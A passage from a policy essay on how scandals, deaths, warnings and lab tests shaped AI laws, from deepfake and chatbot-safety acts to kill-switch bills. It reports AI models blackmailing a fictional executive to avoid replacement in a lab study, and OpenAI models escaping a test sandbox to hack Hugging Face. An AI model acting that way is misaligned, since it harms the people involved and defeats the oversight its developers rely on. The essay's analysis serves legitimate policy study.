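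The state-level record fits the first column well. By January 2026, 47 states had some kind of deepfake law, according to Recording Law, and more than 40 had made it a crime to share intimate images, real or fake, without consent. The site's figures are best treated as approximate, but they would have to be badly wrong for fewer than half the states to have such laws.

### The DEFIANCE Act

In late January 2024, users of the social network X spread sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift. Within about a week, Senator Dick Durbin and three colleagues introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it that July, but the House never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended.

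Durbin reintroduced the DEFIANCE Act on 21 May 2025. wtfvote.us' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* lists no further action for 237 days. Around New Year 2026, people began using Grok, a chatbot built into X, to make sexual images of real women and children. On 13 January the Senate took the bill out of committee and passed it unanimously. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) linked the vote to the uproar.

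This is one of the clearest signs in the record that an event affected the timing of a vote. The bill hadn't become cheaper or less controversial over those 237 days. The Senate has now passed the DEFIANCE Act twice, both times after a scandal on X. Either vote alone could be a coincidence, since a sponsor can ask for unanimous consent on any day the Senate sits.

The House has been the obstacle both times. On 17 November 2026, 308 days after the Senate vote, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) described the bill as stalled. Hilton, a television personality who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist, had also pushed for a House vote in January. The House's own version had been in its Judiciary Committee since May 2025 (Riverfront Times, *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*). If the House doesn't vote before the session ends, the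 sponsors will have to start again. Their chances may improve then, because the House sponsor is a Democrat and Democrats won control of the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The predictions therefore held for this bill in one chamber but failed in the other. It still isn't law, despite famous victims, two waves of publicity and support from both parties.

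### South Korea in 2024

South Korea acted much faster. In late August 2024, Korean media reported that people were sharing sexual deepfakes of women and girls, many of them students, in groups on the messaging app Telegram. On 26 September the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such material, punishable by up to three years in prison. The new law also raised the penalty for making it, which was already a crime.

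Few of the victims were publicly named, so a famous victim can't explain how quickly legislators acted. But the public saw evidence that this was happening to girls at many schools at once, which made it easy for parents to imagine their own daughters among them. South Korea had also had a scandal over sexual blackmail on Telegram in 2020, and its legislators had a recent law to amend. The case is another reason not to rely too heavily on the identifiable victim effect.

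### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

The chatbot deaths are neither misuse nor loss of control. They are closer to ordinary cases about unsafe products.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become intensely attached to a companion chatbot, a program that acts as a friend or partner. Few people outside his family connected his death with AI until that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, the company that ran the chatbot. She alleged that the chatbot's design had drawn him in and that it had failed to refer him to help. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on her claims.

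California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, in early 2025, and Garcia testified for it at several hearings. On 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. About two weeks later, SB 243 passed by 33 votes to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, published by Padilla's office.

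SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, including a referral to a crisis service. They must also remind minors that the chatbot isn't human, and families can sue a company that breaks the rules. The law also requires yearly reports on the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts. Those reports could give legislators what Kingdon calls an indicator, which they lacked when they voted. Until then, two deaths and a handful of lawsuits are very little evidence of how often chatbots contribute to suicides or prevent them.

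In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Most of them would have had such thoughts without ChatGPT, so the figure is an estimate of how many people a good safeguard could reach, not of how many people chatbots have harmed.

### From disclosure to audits

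Legislators were still interested in chatbots a year after SB 243. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that Raine's mother brought a photograph of her son to the event. Companies must now assess the risks their companion chatbots pose to children and, in some cases, tell parents when a child threatens self-harm. They also need independent audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

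Since November 2025, New York had required companion chatbots to identify themselves as machines and respond to signs of suicidal thinking (The Indian Express, *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*). In October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul, then running for re-election, signed a law against twelve "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to children, including flattery, claims to have feelings and encouragement to keep secrets. The policy analyst Justine Gluck warned in the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) that the law leaves several categories vague. For instance, it doesn't define flattery, so a company can't be sure whether its chatbot may praise a child's essay.

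A flood is over within days, and interest in flood insurance then fades, but new lawsuits over chatbots have kept arriving. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 alone. Each suit gives the press another story and legislators another reason to revisit the subject. That may be why the laws have become stricter over time, though legislators may also have learned about gaps in the early rules.

### The GUARD Act

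Congress has moved more slowly. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, nine weeks after the Raine family's lawsuit. It would ban companion chatbots for people under 18 and require companies to check users' ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in April 2026, with several bereaved parents in the room.

Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that, before advancing the bill, the committee softened a provision that would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that might have sexual conversations with minors. The committee also limited the age checks to companion chatbots, which the bill defines as those designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy.

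That narrower definition could leave out ChatGPT, a general assistant that helped to inspire the bill. Adam Raine began by asking it for help with homework, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Lawyers could argue either way about whether ChatGPT is "designed" for companionship. The bill's rule against encouraging self-harm applies to all chatbots, so the gap affects only the ban and the age checks.

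The vote did not lead to a quick law. Senators Alex Padilla and Ted Cruz voted yes but said the bill still needed work, and nobody had scheduled a full Senate vote. Six months later, the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. The unanimous committee vote let each member side with the parents without settling what the law would require.

### An espionage campaign without a face

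On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world. It believed the hackers worked for the Chinese state. It said the AI had done 80–90% of the work with little human direction, and that a small number of the attacks had succeeded. Anthropic didn't name the organisations.

The campaign was a more serious misuse of AI than a schoolboy's deepfake, and it showed that AI could make a skilled kind of crime much cheaper to commit. Within two weeks, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. But no statute can be clearly traced to the campaign. In July 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems by themselves, which also made it hard to tell which event had prompted a new cybersecurity bill.

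The outcome matches the second column, but the lack of a victim is only one possible reason. Breaking into computers had been a federal crime for decades, while many states had no law that clearly covered a fake nude of an adult. A new offence would also have done little to deter hackers protected by their own government. Legislators may have passed no law because they couldn't think of a useful one. The public also had to rely solely on the account of a company that sells AI, including AI for defending against such attacks.

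A better comparison would be an AI-aided attack on a hospital in which a patient died and the family went to the press. If legislators quickly imposed new duties on AI companies, that would suggest that the lack of such a victim mattered in 2025. If they only held hearings, the gap in the law would be the better explanation.

### Were these laws just cheap and popular?

A sceptic could argue that all these laws passed because they were easy to pass, not because of fear, and that the victims' stories only helped to publicise them. Nobody campaigns in favour of sexual deepfakes, a legislature gives up almost nothing by creating a new offence, and few companies will fight a law whose main targets are individual abusers.

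There is good evidence for part of this. More than a hundred organisations, including technology companies, endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act signed into law*, a notice from the US National Association of Counties. The NO FAKES Act would be much more expensive for the industry. It covers AI copies of anyone's voice or appearance, and platforms could owe up to $750,000 for each work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). In June 2026, more than a year after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, the NO FAKES Act was still awaiting a committee vote.

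Legislators also tend to drop the more burdensome parts of bills. In June 2026 the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, eleven more than it needed under a fast-track procedure. The package would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which is easy to do, but it left out a "duty of care" that would have made platforms put children's safety first when designing their products, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

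California offers a closer comparison. On the same day in October 2025, Governor Newsom signed one chatbot bill, SB 243, and vetoed another, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from minors unless the company could show that they weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms. The same deaths led legislators to pass both bills, but they didn't persuade Newsom to sign the more restrictive one, which he thought was so broad that it might amount to a ban.

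The DEFIANCE Act is the hardest case for the sceptic, because it would have passed in 2024 if low cost to companies and popularity were enough. It would cost companies even less than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, since victims could sue only the people who make or share the images. One of its House sponsors, Laurel Lee, stressed in Roll Call's *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* (2026) that it creates no claim against a technology company. Microsoft and Snap endorse it, OpenAI joined them in June 2026, and its 70 House co-sponsors are split evenly between the parties, according to UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill*. Even the Center for Democracy and Technology, which criticised the TAKE IT DOWN Act, supports it.

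Unlike the DEFIANCE Act, the TAKE IT DOWN Act also had the first lady's public support and a president who had promised to sign it. That may have persuaded House leaders to schedule a vote. The two bills dealt with the same harm and had similar victims, so neither vividness nor cost explains why only one passed the House.

Some laws have also passed despite real opposition. SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) notes that some technology companies and child protection groups opposed SB 243. Industry groups also fought AB 1709, a California law against addictive social media features for children under 16, but Newsom signed it on the same day as Adam's Law. Hawley complained of a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign" against the GUARD Act, but no committee member voted against the bill.

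The sceptic also assumes that companies' support had nothing to do with the publicity. OpenAI backed Adam's Law while defending itself against a lawsuit by Adam's parents, when opposing the bill in public would have been very awkward. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* reports that by then OpenAI also had a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with built-in protections, so the new duties may have been less of a burden than they would have been a year earlier. If a death leads a company to change its product and then drop its objections, low opposition is partly a result of the death.

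The evidence fits both explanations. Publicity seems to affect when legislators act, as the Senate's sudden vote on the DEFIANCE Act suggests, while cost and opposition limit what they are willing to require. But neither explanation fully accounts for two laws California adopted on 9 September 2026, the day before Adam's Law, to set standards for independent auditors of AI systems and create a public register of those auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the two laws as a way to stop companies from being the only judges of their own technology. Neither law is named after a victim, and their sponsors argued mainly from what more powerful systems might do.

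## Warnings and laboratory demonstrations in place of a disaster

California's laws on AI auditors are unusual because legislators mostly act on harms that have already happened. Until AI agents broke into companies' systems in July 2026, nobody could point to a public disaster in which people had lost control of AI. People who wanted laws to prevent such a loss of control had to rely on expert warnings, fiction, and laboratory tests in which AI systems misbehaved.

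### Why unprecedented risks get less attention

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls the neglect of rare catastrophes a "tragedy of the uncommons". The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn to limit fishing after some fisheries collapse, but they can't learn that way from a catastrophe they would suffer only once. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that this inability to learn from experience is a better reason for early precautions than uncertainty about the odds.

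Wiener attributes the neglect partly to an "unavailability heuristic" (people have no examples to recall) and partly to numbness to very large numbers of victims. He also cites "underdeterrence", meaning the threat of punishment is too weak to prevent the harm. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

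Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks that experiencing small hazards can make people less ready for large ones. His paper *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) cites research on flood control. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but people felt safe and took fewer precautions, so each flood did much more damage and average yearly damage rose. AI companies that quickly fix small failures could give people the same false sense of security.

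Yudkowsky also suggests that people think about extinction differently from other deaths. He writes that some people who would never hurt a child respond to the idea of extinction by saying that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

Warnings look clearer after a disaster than before it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city should have guarded against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. The flood seemed too unlikely to justify precautions to 76% of those who knew only what the city had known, while 57% of those who also knew that the flood had happened thought the city negligent. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because of a faulty seal. Engineers had seen signs of trouble, but preventing the disaster would have meant acting on every other warning that looked as serious.

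Loss of control has no local constituency either. A member of Congress whose district floods can campaign for a levee there. If a safety law protected everyone equally, each of the 435 House districts would get about 0.2% of the benefit, so no member would have a special reason to push for it. The costs would fall mainly on a few AI companies, much as inspection costs fall on dam owners.

### *WarGames*, *The Day After* and *The Cobra Event*

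In June 1983, President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. On 8 June, according to MEL Magazine, he described the plot to officials and members of Congress and asked whether it could really happen. The New York Times' *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) reports that General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". About fifteen months later, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers.

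The link between the film and the directive is fairly well documented, although most accounts go back to one journalist, Fred Kaplan. MEL Magazine relies on his book, and Modern War Institute's *Fred Kaplan Discusses Cyber Warfare, Secrecy* summarises a talk he gave. Kaplan (2016) describes how the film led to the directive. Vessey passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), and Latham became the directive's main author.

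Latham had once worked for the NSA, and the directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including private ones. The film may therefore have given people who already had a remedy in mind a chance to get it adopted. Congress later overrode the directive because the law barred the NSA from spying on Americans.

The film's effect on Congress is harder to isolate. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* notes that legislators watched clips from it at hearings. But that same summer the public learned that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Congress had also been studying computer crime for about a decade before it passed a law against it in 1984. The film drew attention to outside hackers, although dishonest employees committed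 much more of this crime.

Claims about *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, are weaker. Reagan saw it in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In a White House memo, an aide predicted that the film could significantly affect public opinion (Hopkins, 1983). Craig (2023) credits it with helping to bring about a "stark reversal" in Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union. Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie* concludes from the same diary that Reagan thought the film supported the tough policy he already had.

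The diary is good evidence of how Reagan felt, but not of what he would have done without the film. That autumn was already tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September. Euronews' *Culture Re-View* (2023) repeats a popular story that, after signing a nuclear arms treaty in 1987, Reagan sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram giving the film some of the credit. Meyer later called the telegram a myth.

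Similarly, President Clinton by many accounts asked officials about germ weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's 1997 novel about a biological attack on New York. The novel can't have started the government's interest, because Congress had passed a law on preparing for chemical and biological attacks in 1996, the year after a cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

A film or a novel can at least prompt a useful question, as happened in 1983, when Reagan put one to people who could find out the answer.

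### The expert letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement.

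The letters reached politicians and the public at the same time, as a disaster does. But there were no victims, and the second letter proposed no remedy that a legislator could turn into a bill. A voter could agree with it without giving anything up. The number of signatures is also weak evidence of how many people had reached their view independently.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The letters may have encouraged him, but ChatGPT had become a worldwide success only months before they appeared, so officials would probably have taken an interest in AI without them. A president can issue an executive order much faster than Congress can pass a statute, but a later president can revoke it just as quickly, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025.

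### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came close to regulating catastrophic AI risk in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

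The legislature passed the bill in August despite the lack of a disaster. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September after heavy opposition from the industry. In his veto message he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. He also wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do, which is a reasonable demand but much harder to meet for a risk that has never materialised.

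Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report "critical safety incidents", with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that these incidents include loss of control, which the experts' report had also mentioned.

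The law counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but not when the deception happens in a test designed to produce it. Companies therefore don't have to report laboratory demonstrations of such deception, even though these may have helped persuade legislators that it was possible.

No disaster occurred between Newsom's veto of the first bill and his signing of the second. The second bill required much less of companies, and Newsom could cite expert advice. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, another law on the most advanced models, in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. This supports the prediction that laws passed before any disaster will mostly require disclosure and reporting, though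 two states are a small sample.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy assess how likely various AI incidents are, including loss of control. The bill's definition of loss of control includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that answers in English after someone tells it to use French.

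Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions of loss of control will lead to false alarms and make people sceptical of the real danger. They propose three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A legislator could then require a brief report for a deviation and an emergency plan for bounded loss of control.

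### What a laboratory test can show

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Its researchers placed 16 AI models from several companies in simulated workplaces, where the models could read and send emails. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models at least sometimes tried to blackmail him. The executive and the company were fictional, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

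The study gave campaigners a short story about a machine turning on a person, which they had lacked. But researchers had constructed the scenario, leaving the model few ways to avoid replacement other than blackmail and putting the compromising emails where it would find them. Critics of such tests argue that lawmakers will remember the blackmail but not how the test was set up.

How much a test should change someone's mind depends on how often harmless models would fail it too. Suppose a legislator thinks it 10% likely that a model would turn on its users in real life. A bad result would make the same headline whether the test was contrived or realistic, but it should change her estimate by different amounts. If a contrived test makes 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones misbehave, a bad result should raise her estimate only to about 14%. If a more realistic test makes 90% of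 dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones misbehave, her estimate should rise to 50%.

Most of the published tests have weaknesses of this kind. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deceiving people strategically or resisting shutdown. Three of the researchers rated whether each study measured the property it was meant to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. A study that failed badly on any of these counted as merely speculative evidence.

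The reviewers judged the evidence for six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". Evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers was contradictory, and evidence on whether models understand their own situation slightly favoured the view that they do not. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The two lead authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so they had no obvious motive to understate the evidence. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

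Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the harm, and they do not conclude that the risk is small. The rating mostly reflects flawed tests rather than tests that models passed. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so they were out of date when the paper appeared in October 2026. A fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties may also be irresponsible; for example, nobody should release an AI system onto the internet to find out whether it can spread.

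For that reason, Uuk and colleagues want regulators to expect less evidence of loss of control than of simpler risks. But anyone could claim the same allowance for an imaginary risk that sounded too dangerous to test. It is easier to accept their advice to pay for more realistic tests and independent testers, without taking resources away from risks that have better evidence behind them.

### The order of 2 June 2026

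A model's measured abilities can also serve as a warning. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave access only to selected organisations. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. MeriTalk reports that the order told agencies to set up a scheme in which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

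Mythos Preview may well have prompted the order. The timing fits, and so does the content, since Anthropic had released the model to chosen partners first. But this evidence is circumstantial. Other companies' models were also getting better at hacking, and officials could have been planning such a scheme for months. Drafts of the order, or testimony from the people who wrote them, would be much better evidence.

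The order placed little burden on companies, even if the model did prompt it. It is voluntary and expressly does not authorise the government to require a licence for new models. The ability to find security flaws is also dangerous mainly when criminals or hostile states use it, so the order is weak evidence that officials were worried about loss of control.

### Making a distant risk feel close

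Researchers have studied whether people can come to take a danger more seriously without experiencing it. In March 2026, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares gave a short talk, Kestin raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, assuming that AI companies went largely unhindered.

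The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median was the range chosen by the middle person of 89, so it could jump by 20 points when only a few people changed their answers. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

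The study had no comparison group, one of its two authors gave the talk, and about half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys. The audience was also far from typical, since its average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey. Nobody checked whether the change lasted a week.

In a better-controlled study, *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a more personal method, an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other, with 894, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. Comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system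 to write about something unrelated.

Writing the personal story made both risks feel closer, by slightly more than a third of a standard deviation compared with reading the expert's story. Its effects on what people wanted the government to do were less consistent. Support for protecting satellites was 0.54 standard deviations higher than among people who read the expert's story, but support for science funding was only 0.16 higher. When the comparison was with unrelated writing instead, the effect on science funding could have been due to chance.

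Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites, because the subject divides people less. They also measured attitudes differently in the second experiment, which may explain part of the gap. Loss of control over AI is like the satellite attack in that few people have experienced anything similar, but opinion on AI regulation could become as divided as opinion on public spending. It would take an experiment on AI to settle which comparison is better.

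A story can also make a risk feel close without making it more likely. Yudkowsky describes a study in which business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. Those asked about the flight home offered an average of $17.19, while those asked about the whole trip, which included that flight, offered $7.44. This is another conjunction error, like the Dutch politicians' estimates for the Groningen earthquake.

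The same problem affects stories about AI. A story with seven independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 48% chance of coming true. Seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, have a 52% chance of causing at least one. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to overestimate the first figure and underestimate the second. Legislators would therefore do better to ask for protection against many kinds of failure, even though this bias gives campaigners a reason to describe one escape in detail.

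### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that talk of extinction shifts governments' attention from harms AI is already causing to speculative long-term risks. They compared three texts, one from Soares's institute, one by Marc Andreessen and one from a group of researchers who focus on present harms. The texts reflect different ways of thinking about AI, but comparing them can't show that talk of extinction changed any government's priorities.

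Hoes and Gilardi's experiment found that warnings about existential risk from AI did not make the public less worried about its immediate harms. A legislature might still neglect those harms, because the time a committee spends on one bill is not available for another.

The lawmaking record so far gives the objection little support. Newsom signed SB 53 and California's first chatbot law in the same autumn, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on risk evaluation a month before the GUARD Act. Nearly every state had a deepfake law by January 2026, while only California and New York had enacted laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

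## The AI agent breaches of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, legislators who worried about losing control of AI finally had a real incident to cite. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had got into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of the usual restrictions relaxed. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the models left the test environment, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. They got into some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or data.

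Other incidents followed. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 6 August, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the continuing hacks made a law more urgent.

### What the breach had and what it lacked

The Hugging Face breach was easy to describe, and a famous company was at fault. Lieu's office said in one sentence that an OpenAI model "went rogue", escaped its test environment and hacked another company. The breach fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was sudden and rare and revealed possible future harm.

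But the victim was a company. Nobody died, so no bereaved parent could testify, and there was no footage. Even in November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted that the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. The breach could move legislators only as Three Mile Island did, as a sign of worse to come.

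It is debatable how bad a sign this was. OpenAI had told the models to hack, so the surprise was that they hacked a real company. That is good evidence that a developer's test environment can fail, but much weaker evidence that AI systems will turn against people unprompted. It was probably a "deviation", the mildest of the three degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues proposed.

### Bills that were already written

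Members of Congress introduced two major bills within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, but both texts predated the news.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Did the proposal predate the news? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | Yes, the draft is dated 13 July |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act introduced | Yes, it grew out of a draft of 4 June |
| 3 September | Stop Rogue AI Act unveiled | No sign of an earlier draft |
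| 15 September | Push for a vote on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill reported | Yes, it dates from 2025 |
| 29 September | Voluntary White House accord signed | Unclear |
| 3 November | Midterm elections | – |
| 10 November | American AI Security Act introduced | No sign of an earlier draft |

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the Kill Switch Act. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), one supporter praised them for acting "before a crisis forces the question", although the same press release cited the breach as a reason for the bill. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had published a 269-page draft in June. They then split it into 11 bills to suit the committees that would handle them, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

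The timing of another measure is even more misleading. On 4 June, a House committee approved a provision to set up a programme for reporting AI incidents in the Defense Department (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The full House passed the defence bill containing it on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*), so anyone matching events to votes could mistake the provision for a response.

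Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also used the breaches to promote an existing bill, which would create a federal programme to evaluate AI risks. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) had already attacked the proposal in April. In September, the senators asked Senate leaders for a vote, writing that agent "swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

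The clearest new response was mild. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act 44 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would give a federal standards agency a year to write security standards for AI agents. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though companies bidding for federal contracts would face pressure to meet them.

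Gottheimer and Lawler went further with the American AI Security Act, which they announced on 18 September and introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency up to 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a powerful model before release. MeriTalk reports that the agency would look for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill therefore mainly addresses misuse, even though it followed a failure of control.

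### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the breach?

The Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Developers would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a shutdown. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day. Lieu's office said the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the breach, but it may not apply to a breach like that one.

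U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a covered incident as any of four things:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

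The Hugging Face breach could count as the last of these, but the bill covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The bill also applies only to companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), drawing on Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), notes that the breach began inside a test and used a model OpenAI hadn't released.

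The government could reasonably reply that the bill requires red-teaming to take place in a "controlled environment", and that a model that has reached the open internet is no longer in one. It could also point out that more than one model took part. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol among them, and the bill could apply to that model if OpenAI was already selling access to it. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and a court might side with either party.

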